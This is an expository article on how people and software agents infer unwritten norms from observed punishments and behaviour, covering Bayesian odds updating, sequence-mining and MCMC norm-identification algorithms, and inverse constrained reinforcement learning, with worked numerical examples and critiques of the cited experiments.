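# How agents infer norms from observed punishments, and how that inference goes wrong

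## What an observed punishment can tell an onlooker

People who join a group have to learn its norms, the mostly unwritten rules about what members may, must and must not do. They do much of this learning by watching, and punishment is among the more informative things to watch. Punishment here includes a frown or a cold silence as well as a fine. Psychologists and philosophers study how people infer the rule behind a punishment, and computer scientists now ask whether software agents can do the same. The observer is the person or machine that watches the punishment. A newcomer is an observer who enters a group without knowing its norms but has to act there.

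*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests software agents' ability to infer norms from observed punishments, begins with a new staff member's first day in a care home. The common room has unwritten local expectations about where to walk, when the television channel may change and how residents line up for snacks. A care robot would face the same problem of learning them. Suppose the new worker or the robot sees a colleague use the remote control to switch channels. A nurse across the room says sharply, "Not now," and the colleague puts the remote down. Perhaps staff must not change the channel during a programme, or only residents may touch the remote. Perhaps the colleague should have been serving snacks, and the television has nothing to do with it. The nurse may also just have a headache. The observer has only the nurse's two words to go on, and they are consistent with all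 of these explanations.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a rule that a group treats as binding and backs with sanctions. It may forbid an act (a prohibition) or require one (an obligation). A sanction is a visible act of disapproval or punishment directed at someone for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and physical violence as sanctions.

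Some definitions of a norm don't include sanctions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 conference paper, defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. By that definition, a community could have a norm for years without punishing anybody. This seems right, but an onlooker can't learn a norm from punishments if nobody breaks it or nobody enforces it, so the narrower definition, which includes sanctions, better fits this kind of learning.

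Much of what people in a group do alike has no norm behind it. In an example from the same conference paper, many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other, whereas they do demand that others queue for the coffee. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from widespread preferences, such as taking milk, by what the preference depends on. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises her framework, people who follow a norm prefer to conform provided that they hold certain expectations about what others do and think, while some shared practices rest on preferences with no such condition. Someone who likes milk in their coffee would add it even if nobody else did. Other regularities have physical causes. People walk upright because of their anatomy, and they go round a wall because they cannot go through it. Li and colleagues built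 the distinction between physical limits and norms into NormGym, a simulated grid of rooms such as cafés and shops. Walls block movement there, but a move that breaks the hidden norm succeeds and is publicly sanctioned afterwards. An agent therefore cannot learn what the community permits by learning which moves are possible.

People often mistake common behaviour for required behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a series of studies in which children and adults in the United States and China learned that a behaviour was common in a group and then thought worse of members who did otherwise, even though nobody had told them of any rule.

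A sanction helps because it is much harder to explain as a mere habit of the group. It is especially useful for prohibitions because, as *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out, there is usually nothing to see when people obey them. Nobody is praised for leaving another person's ice cream alone, so the rule may become visible only when someone breaks it and is scolded. Obligations pose a different difficulty because the offence is something the person did not do, such as the colleague not serving snacks. An observer who looks for an offending act will probably settle on whatever the person was doing at the time.

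### Deterring the target and informing the bystanders

Punishment can change behaviour simply by giving people a penalty to avoid. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) distinguishes this deterrent effect from a communicative one, in which the punishment expresses disapproval and people adopt a norm against the act. The communicative effect can last longer, because people who have adopted a norm are likely to comply even when they are unlikely to be caught. Bystanders can also learn the norm without being punished themselves. In the care home, the nurse's rebuke deters one colleague from switching channels and also shows everyone within earshot that the nurse disapproves of it.

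An onlooker may also learn from a punishment how to respond to violations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, published in January 2026, proposes that people who watch others enforce a few norms learn a general pattern of enforcement, which they can apply to violations they have never seen before.

How much a bystander learns depends partly on who does the punishing. Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the violation did not harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts it with second-party retaliation, in which the injured person hits back according to a private sense of right and wrong. Some theorists go further and make third-party punishment part of what a social norm is. Their reason, according to *Human and nonhuman norms*, is that the reaction of an injured party often needs no norm to explain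 it. (The same article notes considerable disagreement about how far people outside Western societies and laboratory games punish in this way.)

Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, tested whether observers respond differently depending on who delivers the punishment. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In China, 122 students read the same rebuke to a player who had given away only 20 points out of 100. Half believed that it came from the player who had received the 20 points, and half that it came from an uninvolved third player. Those who thought the third player had written it guessed that other students would give 29.3 points on average, compared with 25.6 in the other group, and that other students would think 31.9 points right, compared with 28.0. They also gave more when their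 own turn came, 37.1 points compared with 31.5, with no threat of punishment. A second experiment, with 120 students and fines instead of words, produced results in the same direction.

These differences are moderate, and neither experiment had a group that saw no punishment. So the results show that the source of a rebuke matters to observers, but not how much a victim's rebuke teaches by itself. They do make it hard to treat punishment as only a deterrent, since the dictator who received the rebuke was a stranger to the students and no one could punish the students themselves.

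### Sanctions as information and sanctions as reward

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes the informing role of punishment central. It models a person as something like a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a sequence continues. Such a person acts by completing a pattern, predicting what someone like them would do in the situation, and their memories are part of the context for that prediction. In one example, a woman named Alice has an apple and a banana in front of her. Remembering that a friend asked her to save the apple for him makes her less likely to eat that apple today, while remembering that eating apples is forbidden makes her less likely to eat apples in a great many situations.

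A sanction, on this theory, is a piece of socially caused information that reverses which of two acts is the likelier. Write *p* for the probability that the person produces an act, *c* for the context and *s* for the sanction. Let *a′* be the act that the person would otherwise have favoured and *a* the alternative. Then

*p*(*a′* | *c*) > *p*(*a* | *c*), but *p*(*a′* | *c*, *s*) < *p*(*a* | *c*, *s*).

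A person's probabilities can change even if they did nothing wrong. They need only remember that some unknown person did *a′* and that somebody reacted badly. A behaviour counts as normative when a conventional pattern of such reactions encourages it or discourages its opposite, and the pattern holds among strangers, not only within a family or a circle of friends.

Leibo and colleagues set this against the treatment of punishment in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total over time. The number is the reward, and "scalar" only means that it is a single number. NormGym offers a simple case. On each step the newcomer's reward is

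*R* = *R*(task) − *λω*,

where *R*(task) is what the step earns towards the newcomer's own errand, *ω* is 1 if the community sanctions the newcomer's move and 0 if it does not, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. If a step earns 1 point and the penalty is 3, a sanctioned step comes to −2. The −2 is the same whether the newcomer jumped a queue or walked through a forbidden zone, and it arrives only after the newcomer's own offence.

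In the theory of appropriateness, a sanction conveys information about how people ought to behave, so it can influence people it doesn't penalize. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, so it doesn't work as a penalty. But the friend now has a different idea of how prime ministers ought to behave, and may judge and vote accordingly. Leibo and colleagues also hold that people have to learn from those around them that a given remark or gesture expresses disapproval.

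The contrast is real but not absolute. In NormGym every agent's sanctions are public, so a reinforcement learner could in principle discover that a mark over another agent's head predicts a penalty for itself. Li and colleagues trained a standard learner of this kind, a deep Q-network, from scratch on each norm for a million steps, and it did poorly. The better of two versions completed its errands without a violation in 12.7% of test episodes on familiar floor plans and 2.0% on new ones, while the best human performances on each norm averaged 88% on both. The comparison can't show that the form of the reward caused the gap, because the human players also had a lifetime of experience with norms. Leibo and colleagues think any realistic model should have that kind of head start.

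Their theory also has gaps. They conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms, and they argue for this without running an experiment. Their formal definition identifies a sanction by its effect, so a frown that changes nobody's mind would not qualify. The definition also leaves out the punisher's motive. If the nurse snapped because of a headache, the memory of "Not now" would still make the new worker less likely to touch the remote. One such episode does not create a norm in the group, which would need a shared pattern of reactions, but it can lead the observer to believe that a norm exists.

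### Reasoning from what is visible to what is hidden

In the common room, the observer sees an act, its setting, a punisher, a target and a response, but not the rule, and the response may reveal little about it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that people commonly sanction each other by silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the offence. In their experiment, software agents enforced a hidden rule on a newcomer by answering its messages with "No response."

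The onlooker also can't see the enforcement rate, the probability that someone notices a violation and sanctions it. In NormGym this rate is 100%, and a red cross marks the offender at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real settings are noisier. When a channel change passes without comment, that is good evidence that no rule forbids it if the nurse objects to nearly every forbidden change, but very weak evidence if the nurse is usually too busy to look up.

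Observers may also wonder about the punisher's motive, such as whether the nurse cares about the rule, dislikes the colleague or wants to watch the programme. Radkani and colleagues find that people revise their opinions of the punisher and of the act together. A stray punishment is one that no norm violation caused, for example one given out of malice, rivalry or error. To an onlooker, it can look exactly like a punishment that a violation did cause.

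With so much out of view the observer can rarely be certain, and has to ask instead how far a punishment should shift belief. The standard answer is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to state in odds. The odds say how much more probable one hypothesis is than another. Suppose that it rains on one day in five, so that before looking outside a person should put the odds of rain at 1 to 4. A neighbour walks past with an umbrella. This neighbour carries one on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry days, which makes the umbrella three times as probable if the day is a rainy one. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply:

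new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of rain become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Although one would expect an umbrella on a wet day, rain is still the less likely hypothesis, because it was unlikely to begin with and people also carry umbrellas on dry days. If a second neighbour with the same habits independently took an umbrella, the odds would triple again to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the second neighbour took one only after seeing the first neighbour's, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 4.

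An observer of the nurse's rebuke can likewise ask how much more probable the rebuke would be if the suspected rule existed than if it did not. This reasoning can fail in four main ways. The observer may infer a spurious norm, a rule that the group does not hold, as the new worker would if the nurse's headache caused the rebuke and the worker took it as a ban on touching the remote. Norms may drift, so that what a group or a learner treats as forbidden changes without anyone deciding to change it. People may punish because others have and not on their own judgement, like the neighbour who copied someone else in carrying an umbrella, and so produce a punishment cascade. A learner may also show bias amplification, which means that it observes a group punishing some members more readily than others for the same act and ends up judging or punishing more unequally than the group does.

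## Computing the odds of a norm from sanction signals

Bayesian updating needs an estimate of how likely a rebuke is if the rule exists and how likely it is if the rule doesn't. Computer scientists at the University of Otago in New Zealand first built software agents that don't use these probabilities and instead count which events tend to precede a punishment. They then built a Bayesian version with colleagues in Scotland and Brazil. Both kinds of agent watch for signals of disapproval, such as yelling or shaking the head. They recognise these signals from the start but have to work out what the disapproval was for.

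### Counting what comes before a punishment

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) simulates a public park where agents walk, eat and sometimes litter, and a few agents yell at those who litter. An observer keeps a timed record of what everyone within sight does. Suppose agent A eats at time 1, litters at time 2 and walks at time 3, and agent B yells at A at time 4. The observer extracts A's last few actions before the yell from the record, in this case eat, litter and walk. These form an episode, and the number of events in it is the window size, here three. Each further sanction signal, such as another yell, supplies another episode.

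The observer then searches the episodes for recurring acts and sequences. It uses an adaptation of association rule mining, a technique that can find, for example, that people who buy nappies often buy beer too. The observer calculates the share of episodes in which each act appears and drops acts whose share is below a threshold. It combines the remaining acts into pairs, drops the rare pairs, and continues with longer sequences until they are as long as the window. A pair may consist of the same act twice, since people in a park might tolerate someone littering once but punish them the second time.

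In a worked example with ten episodes, eating, littering, and eating followed by littering each appear in all ten, littering followed by eating appears in five, and moving appears in four. A threshold of 50% gives the observer four candidate prohibitions: eating, littering, eating followed by littering, and littering followed by eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only the last. Eating remains a candidate at any threshold because every agent in these episodes had eaten as well as littered.

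The observer cannot tell from this count alone that eating is allowed. It counts how often eating precedes a punishment, but not how often agents eat without anyone objecting. In Bayesian terms, it has only one of the two likelihoods it needs for a likelihood ratio.

Savarimuthu and colleagues weed out false candidates with a verification step, in which the observer asks another agent nearby whether each candidate is a norm. They tried two versions in a park of 100 agents, four of whom punished littering. When observers could ask only the punishers, the last agent identified the norm at iteration 91. When they could ask anyone who already held the norm, the last agent identified it at iteration 7. This comparison comes from a single sample run, and the faster version depends on hearsay. The agent that answers could also lie. As one remedy, the group suggests, but did not test, having the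 observer commit the suspected offence and see what happens.

Verification also doesn't test whether the other agents in the park regard a rule as binding. The four punishers start out enforcing private standards, so an observer who checks a rule with them learns only what four agents in a hundred dislike.

If the observer finds no norm, it can also lower its threshold by five percentage points and look again. This helps it find a norm when several different offences draw punishment and none of them dominates the episodes. But after any punishment, even a stray one, an observer that keeps lowering the threshold will eventually find a candidate norm, so it has to rely on verification to reject false candidates.

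### Finding the act that did not happen

The group's companion algorithm looks for obligations in a simulated restaurant where customers arrive, order, eat, pay, perhaps tip, and leave, and waiters sometimes yell at those who have not tipped. If the observer mines only the punished visits, it finds that customers paid and then left, which is not an offence. It therefore searches the unpunished visits for longer sequences in which customers pay and later leave. The group's example has two such visits, and in both the customer tipped between paying and leaving. Tipping after payment becomes a candidate obligation because the punished visits lacked it. This comparison with unpunished visits provides some of the baseline that the park example lacks.

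The simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters. The results depended heavily on how many events the observer considered before each signal. When it considered only the last event, it singled out tipping in 5% of 20 attempts and listed tipping alongside false candidates in another 65%. When it considered the last five, enough to cover the whole visit, it singled out tipping in 85%.

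Observers recheck their norms at intervals and delete any for which they no longer see sanctions. After the waiters stopped punishing at iteration 300, every agent dropped the tipping norm by iteration 500, which was correct in this case. But Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions also disappear when everyone has accepted a norm and nobody breaks it. An observer that deletes the norm then may go on to break it and be punished.

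Both algorithms also need the sanction to come soon after the offence. If a speeding ticket arrives two days later, no record of practical length will cover both the offence and the ticket.

### Odds against "no norm"

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) replaces the threshold with odds. It represents the agents' world as a graph in which each node is a situation and each edge is an action that leads from one situation to another, so an agent with a goal follows a path from a start node to a destination.

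A norm restricts the path. It may require agents to pass through a certain node at some point, or forbid them to enter it. It may also apply only once an agent has reached a particular node, and then require or forbid a certain node either as the next step or at any later point. This gives six types of norm, and filling in the nodes of a given graph produces the full list of candidates.

For each candidate norm, the observer tracks the odds that it holds compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Odds are useful here because they compare only two hypotheses at a time, while probabilities must add up to 1 across hypotheses that exclude each other, and norms can overlap. Suppose an agent travelling from node *a* to node *d* must go through either *b* or *c*. A ban on stepping from *a* to *b* has the same effect on this journey as a duty to step from *a* to *c*, and both norms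 can hold at once.

After each step of a path the observer notes whether a signal followed. It assumes a small probability *u* of a stray punishment after any step. It also assumes a probability *p*(seen) that somebody observes a violation and a probability *p*(sanc) that an observed violation draws a sanction. Multiplying *p*(seen) by *p*(sanc) gives the enforcement rate, *r*. In the experiments *u* was 0.01 and the other two probabilities were 0.99 each, which makes *r* 0.9801. The probability of what the observer sees after a step is then:

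| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| Step violates the candidate norm | *u* + (1 − *u*)*r* = 0.980 | (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) = 0.020 |
| Step does not violate it | *u* = 0.01 | 1 − *u* = 0.99 |

If a step violates the candidate norm, a signal can be stray or deserved, so the top left entry has two parts. If there are no norms, no step violates anything, and the bottom row applies to the whole path. The likelihood ratio for a step that violates the candidate norm is therefore the top entry divided by the one below it.

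A punished violation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.980/0.01, or about 98. Cranefield and colleagues start every candidate norm at odds of 0.5, so a single punished violation raises the odds to 49. An unpunished violation multiplies the odds by 0.020/0.99, or about 0.02, which lowers them from 0.5 to 0.01. One punished and one unpunished violation together leave the odds at just under 1.

The factor for silence simplifies to 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the enforcement rate. The factor for a signal is large mainly because *u* is small, so an observer who underestimates how often people punish for no good reason will be too easily convinced that a norm exists. In Li and colleagues' NormGym, *r* is 1 and *u* is 0, so a single unpunished violation eliminates a candidate.

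The diamond shows how one journey affects several candidates. Suppose an agent goes from *a* through *b* to *d*, and a signal follows the step to *b* but not the step to *d*.

- "Never enter *b*" rises from 0.5 to 49.
- "From *a*, go next to *c*" also rises to 49, because the agent broke it at the same step.
- "Visit *c* at some point" falls to 0.01. The agent breaks this norm only on finishing the journey without having visited *c*, and no signal came then.
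- "Never enter *c*" stays at 0.5, because the agent did not break it.

The odds of the ban on *c* stay the same because the signal would have to be stray whether that ban or no norm was in force. This is useful when several norms hold at once, since a punishment for breaking one does not count against the others. The odds compare each candidate only with "no norm", as the tie at 49 illustrates, so they do not show that a candidate is the best explanation.

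### What the choice of route adds

The routes that agents choose are also evidence. If agents who could save time by going through *b* keep going round it, perhaps something forbids *b*. Cranefield and colleagues assume that the observer knows which routes are available and can tell where each agent is heading. They also adopt a simple model of choice. With probability *c*, the compliance rate, an agent picks at random among the routes that the norm allows. Otherwise it picks at random among all the routes. The probability of a route, given a norm, is then

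*c* × (its share of the allowed routes) + (1 − *c*) × (its share of all routes),

where a forbidden route has a share of zero among the allowed ones. The observer divides this by the probability of the route with no norm, which is just its share of all routes, and multiplies the odds by the result as well as by the factor from the signals.

In the diamond example, with a compliance rate of 99%, a journey through *c* has a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 if *b* is forbidden, compared with 0.5 if there is no norm. Each such journey nearly doubles the odds of the ban on *b*. The increase depends on how much the norm rules out. If a norm closed one route in ten, a compliant journey would raise its odds by only about 11%. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) use no sanction signals, and their agents learn entirely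 from how others behave.

A violation has the opposite effect. Where 99% of agents comply, a journey through the forbidden *b* is a hundredth as probable as it would be without the norm, so the route factor is 0.01. This almost exactly offsets the factor of 98 from the signal, so the odds of the ban on *b* go from 0.5 to 0.49, whereas the signal alone would have raised them to 49. The ban on *c* ends up with higher odds, about 1, because the agent took the route that this ban allows and stray punishments are assumed to be at least as common as violators. One unpunished journey through *c* would correct this, because it multiplies the odds of the ban on *c* by about 0.0002.

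These figures are less odd than they look, because an observer in a society of near-perfect compliance should be slow to believe it has just seen a violation. If the observer instead expects 30% of agents to ignore the norm, the route factor is 0.3 and the same punished journey raises the odds of a ban on *b* from 0.5 to about 15. So punished violations are most informative where violations are fairly common.

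### How the methods compared

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph of 35 nodes and repeated each experiment 50 times. They compared it with the Otago group's sequence mining and with the method in Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), which first appeared at a workshop in 2013. Without using sanction signals, Oren and Meneguzzi's observer infers an agent's goal, generates the other plans that would have achieved it, and counts which tasks and situations agents pass through and which they avoid.

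Because differently worded norms can allow the same journeys, the experimenters scored the learner's behaviour. Precision is the share of the learner's planned journeys that comply with the true norms. Recall is the share of compliant journeys that the learner is willing to make. The violation rate in the table is the probability that an observed agent disregards the norms when choosing a route, so even at 100% some journeys comply by chance. Scores are average percentages after 20 observations, with precision listed before recall.

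| Violation rate | Bayesian | Sequence mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8 / 95.5 | 45.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67.4 / 85.1 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 56.8 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method is clearly better, but a precision of about 60% means that more than a third of the learner's journeys would still break a norm. When violations were rare, experience did not improve precision much and mostly made the learner more confident about what it was free to do. At a violation rate of 1%, precision was already 62.6% after one observation, while recall rose from 43.2% to 95.5% over the 20 observations.

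The bottom row is the best evidence for the value of signals. When agents disregard the norms completely, their routes reveal nothing about them, yet precision rose from 35.1% after one observation to 56.8% after 20, and recall from 23.0% to 74.2%. In a separate experiment at a violation rate of 30%, Cranefield and colleagues ran the method with and without signals. The signals improved precision and lowered recall, presumably because stray punishments frightened the learner off some permitted routes. (Their conclusion credits the signals with better recall, which does not match this result.)

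They attribute the collapse of the older methods to over-inference. A learner that adopts too many norms rejects every journey that the true norms allow, and both scores fall to zero. This fits plan recognition, which had 25 to 27 norms after 20 observations. Oren and Meneguzzi's observer suspects a prohibition on anything it has never seen anyone do. For everything else, it compares the number of observations for and against a norm. The comparison used a threshold ratio of 0.5, so a norm could pass with almost twice as many observations against it as for it.

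The explanation fits sequence mining less well, because that method inferred between 8 and 17 norms on average, fewer than the Bayesian learner's 18 or so. (The experimenters had the Bayesian learner follow a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, even those with odds below 1.) A more likely reason is that sequence mining picked the wrong norms. It flags whatever often comes before a signal, which on a graph will include the busy nodes that agents pass through on the way to most places, so a learner that avoids the flagged nodes can hardly go anywhere.

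Cranefield and colleagues themselves raise another problem with the comparison. The true norms all belonged to the six types that their method can represent, while the older methods express norms in different terms and may have been unable to state the right answer. The researchers believe the analysis is still valid because it scores behaviour rather than wording. That helps when two methods describe the same restriction differently, but a learner that cannot represent a restriction will not reproduce the behaviour either. The choice of test therefore probably explains part of the Bayesian method's advantage.

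The test also favoured sanctions over route choice as evidence. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, reused the graph and noted that it was actually a tree, a graph without loops. Only one route joins any two nodes of a tree unless agents double back. A compliant journey therefore does not change the odds of a norm, because the agent had no other route to avoid, and route choice can only lower the odds.

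### Searching too many norms to list

On that graph the six types produced 1,932 candidate norms, of which seven were true, and a computer can easily update the odds of each after every observation. But a norm may have conditions, which may have conditions of their own, so a reasonably expressive language can describe infinitely many norms, and a computer cannot update the odds of each one.

Cranefield and Dhiman search such a language without listing every norm in it. Their example is a robot arm that clears coloured blocks from a workspace with three zones. The hidden norm is that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot must put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks may always go in zone 3. A grammar, a set of rules for building expressions, defines every norm the observer can consider. Each rule has a probability, and these probabilities determine each norm's prior.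 The prior probability that there is no norm is one half, and longer conditions are less probable than shorter ones.

The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a set of possibilities by a guided random walk. The program starts from a randomly generated norm. At each step it replaces part of the current norm with a new random part, then compares the new norm with the old one on their priors, how well they explain the observations, and how easily the walk could get from one to the other. The program moves to the new norm if it does better, and may still move if it does worse, with a probability that shrinks as the gap grows. Over a long enough walk, the time spent on each norm should be proportional to its probability given the evidence.

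On the graph, MCMC performed about as well as updating every candidate. At a violation rate of 1%, its precision was 67.8% and its recall 89.9%, compared with 64.8% and 95.5% for updating every candidate. At a violation rate of 30%, MCMC was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall.

In the robot task, the observer saw only the robot's moves and no sanctions. If a norm leaves two zones open for a block, a compliant robot chooses each with probability one half. Cranefield and Dhiman varied the rate at which the robot ignored the norm from 0% to 55%, with three trials at each level. At rates up to about 25%, the most probable norm the search found was either the true one or one with the same effect on the task. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes explained the moves better, so the observer missed a real norm rather than inventing a false one. An observer that obeyed the norm on which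 the walk spent the most time would still have behaved well, with precision of at least 77% and recall of at least 88% at every level.

These results come from one norm in one task, and the walks had not converged. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten walks in each trial and checked whether they were converging on the same distribution. The statistic they used should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but on average it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The search can find a good norm to follow, but the time it spends on a norm is therefore not yet a reliable measure of that norm's probability.

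## Inferring norms as hidden constraints on behaviour

In Cranefield and Dhiman's robot task, the observer saw no sanctions and had to infer the norm from the robot's moves alone. In much robotics research, the observer likewise sees no sanctions and infers what an agent must be avoiding from its goals and actions. Little of this work is about norms, but it offers a general way to infer a prohibition from the behaviour of those who obey it. When this inference fails, seeing a sanction would often help.

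### From goals to constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible. If someone walks past two cafés to reach a third, they presumably prefer the third. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice is then better than another.

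Scobee and Sastry therefore take the goal as known and look for constraints, meaning situations, actions or features of the environment that the agent must avoid. Their example is a general driving model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s², because its engine can't. The method treats both limits as constraints and doesn't distinguish the legal one from the physical one.

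According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so methods that infer constraints generally assume that the observer knows the reward. For example, if walkers avoid a path, an observer who doesn't know what they want can't tell whether the path is forbidden or they just find it ugly.

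### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry assume that agents usually, but not always, choose well. If *C* is a set of constraints, the probability that an agent takes a given path is

*P*(path | *C*) = exp(*R*(path)) / *Z*(*C*),

provided that *C* allows the path, and zero otherwise. *R*(path) is the total reward that the path earns. The exponential function, exp, makes a path about 2.7 times as probable for each extra unit of reward. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over every path that *C* allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

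Suppose that two equally good paths lead to a village, and that ten travellers all take the left one. With no constraint, each traveller goes left with probability 1/2, so the chance that all ten do is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If a rule bans the right-hand path, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024, and an observer who had put the odds of a ban at 1 to 100 should now put them at about 10 to 1.

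If each traveller simply followed the one in front, as with the copied umbrella, the likelihood ratio is only 2.

In general, forbidding some paths makes the remaining ones more probable, so the most likely constraint is the one that eliminates the most probability without eliminating any path that somebody took. The ban on the right path eliminates half of the probability. A ban on a path that few people would have taken anyway eliminates little, so it gains little support. If the right path were worse by two units of reward, about 88% of travellers would go left without any ban, and ten travellers going left in a row would favour the ban by a factor of only 3.6.

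Applied without limits, the rule would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with a penalty for the size of the constraint set, but checking every possible set soon becomes impractical. Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search instead, which adds one constraint at a time:

1. For each single state, action or feature, calculate what share of the expected paths would include it.
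2. Discard any that appear in an observed path, and add the one with the largest share to the set of constraints.
3. Recalculate the expected paths and repeat, stopping when the best remaining constraint hardly improves the match between the expected and observed paths.

The search may miss the best combination of constraints, but after two rounds it has eliminated at least 75% of the probability that the best pair could eliminate. This guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below about 63%.

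In a simulated grid of 81 squares, with 100 journeys from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, the search missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the bottom right would want to move that way, so the absence of such moves did not suggest a ban. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, after learning the reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The search found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist. A stricter stopping rule reduces such false positives but misses more of the real constraints. In the simulation, more demonstrations also reduced false positives.

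Since the search considers states and actions one by one, it suits small grids better than continuous movement. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of constraints with a neural network that takes a situation and an action and returns a number near 1 if the action is allowed and near 0 if it is forbidden. Training alternates between teaching an agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently forbids, and teaching the network to give lower numbers to things the agent does but the expert never does. A penalty discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

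Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is sitting on it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. A learner who has never seen the lion can still infer from the expert's detour that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing why.

### A ban or a pothole

A newcomer to a group needs to know why people avoid a path, though a learner who only has to survive the crossing doesn't. Suppose the right-hand path to the village is legal but has a deep pothole, which the travellers know about and the observer cannot see. The probability that all ten go left is again 1, so the likelihood ratio between a ban and a pothole is 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand travellers. Watching more people helps rule out personal taste, since ten strangers are unlikely to share a liking for the left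 path, but it can't distinguish a ban from a pothole, because both affect every traveller.

The two explanations call for different behaviour. If people avoid the path because of a pothole, someone with a sturdy bicycle might reasonably ride past it, and there is no reason to avoid the path once the council fills the hole in. No one would be entitled to scold a person for walking there, either.

Now an eleventh traveller takes the right path and a bystander scolds them. With the enforcement and stray punishment rates that Cranefield and colleagues used, the scolding is about 98 times as probable under the ban hypothesis as under the pothole hypothesis. When the alternative to a ban was no norm at all, the rarity of violations offset nearly all of that factor. But if people avoid potholes as reliably as they obey bans, the eleventh traveller's choice is equally improbable under both hypotheses,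 so the scolding favours a ban by the full factor of about 98.

A shout is much weaker evidence if the observer is too far away to hear the words, because a bystander may also shout to warn somebody who is about to step into a hole. If half of bystanders would shout such a warning, the factor falls from 98 to about 2.

Scobee and Sastry's method can't use the eleventh traveller's journey. It considers only constraints that every demonstration respects, so a single walk along the right path rules out the ban, whatever the bystander does. They name this requirement as a drawback and suggest relaxing it. The drawback is serious for learning from punishment, because a sanction normally follows a violation, and the violation rules out the norm that the sanction would have revealed. An observer could discard sanctioned journeys before the search, which would keep the ban as a candidate but lose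 the evidence that distinguishes it from the pothole. It would be better to allow for some violations, as Cranefield and colleagues do with their compliance rate.

### Constraints that involve other agents

People also constrain each other. Two pedestrians who swerve apart may both be keeping a polite distance, and neither path makes sense without the other. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) infer such limits between robots, including how far apart they stay and whether one must keep another in sight. They assume that the observed movements form a local Nash equilibrium, meaning no robot could do better by slightly changing its own path while the others kept to theirs. They then look for the limits that would make this true. When they applied an earlier single-agent method to such interactions,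 it failed to recover the limits accurately.

Their observer also keeps every version of the constraint that fits the demonstrations, rather than settling on a single best guess, and treats a plan as safe only if all of those versions allow it. This guarantees safety as long as the true constraint is among the candidates, but it makes the observer somewhat more cautious than necessary. They also prove a limit on what any such observer can learn. If other constraints already keep agents well away from the boundary of a rule, the agents behave identically whether the boundary is there or somewhat further out, so no number of demonstrations will locate it. The undetected ban on diagonal moves in Scobee and Sastry's grid is a milder case of the same problem, in which the agents' goal, rather than other constraints, keeps them away from what the rule forbids.

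*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a robot can infer the position of an obstacle it doesn't know about from a single change in its partner's movement. The robots carry furniture together, and each has a planned movement and a safety filter, a program that changes the plan by the smallest amount needed to avoid a collision. The robot that doesn't know about the obstacle compares its partner's planned and actual movements. If the obstacle is round, the direction of the change shows which way it lies, and the rest of the calculation gives exactly one possible position.

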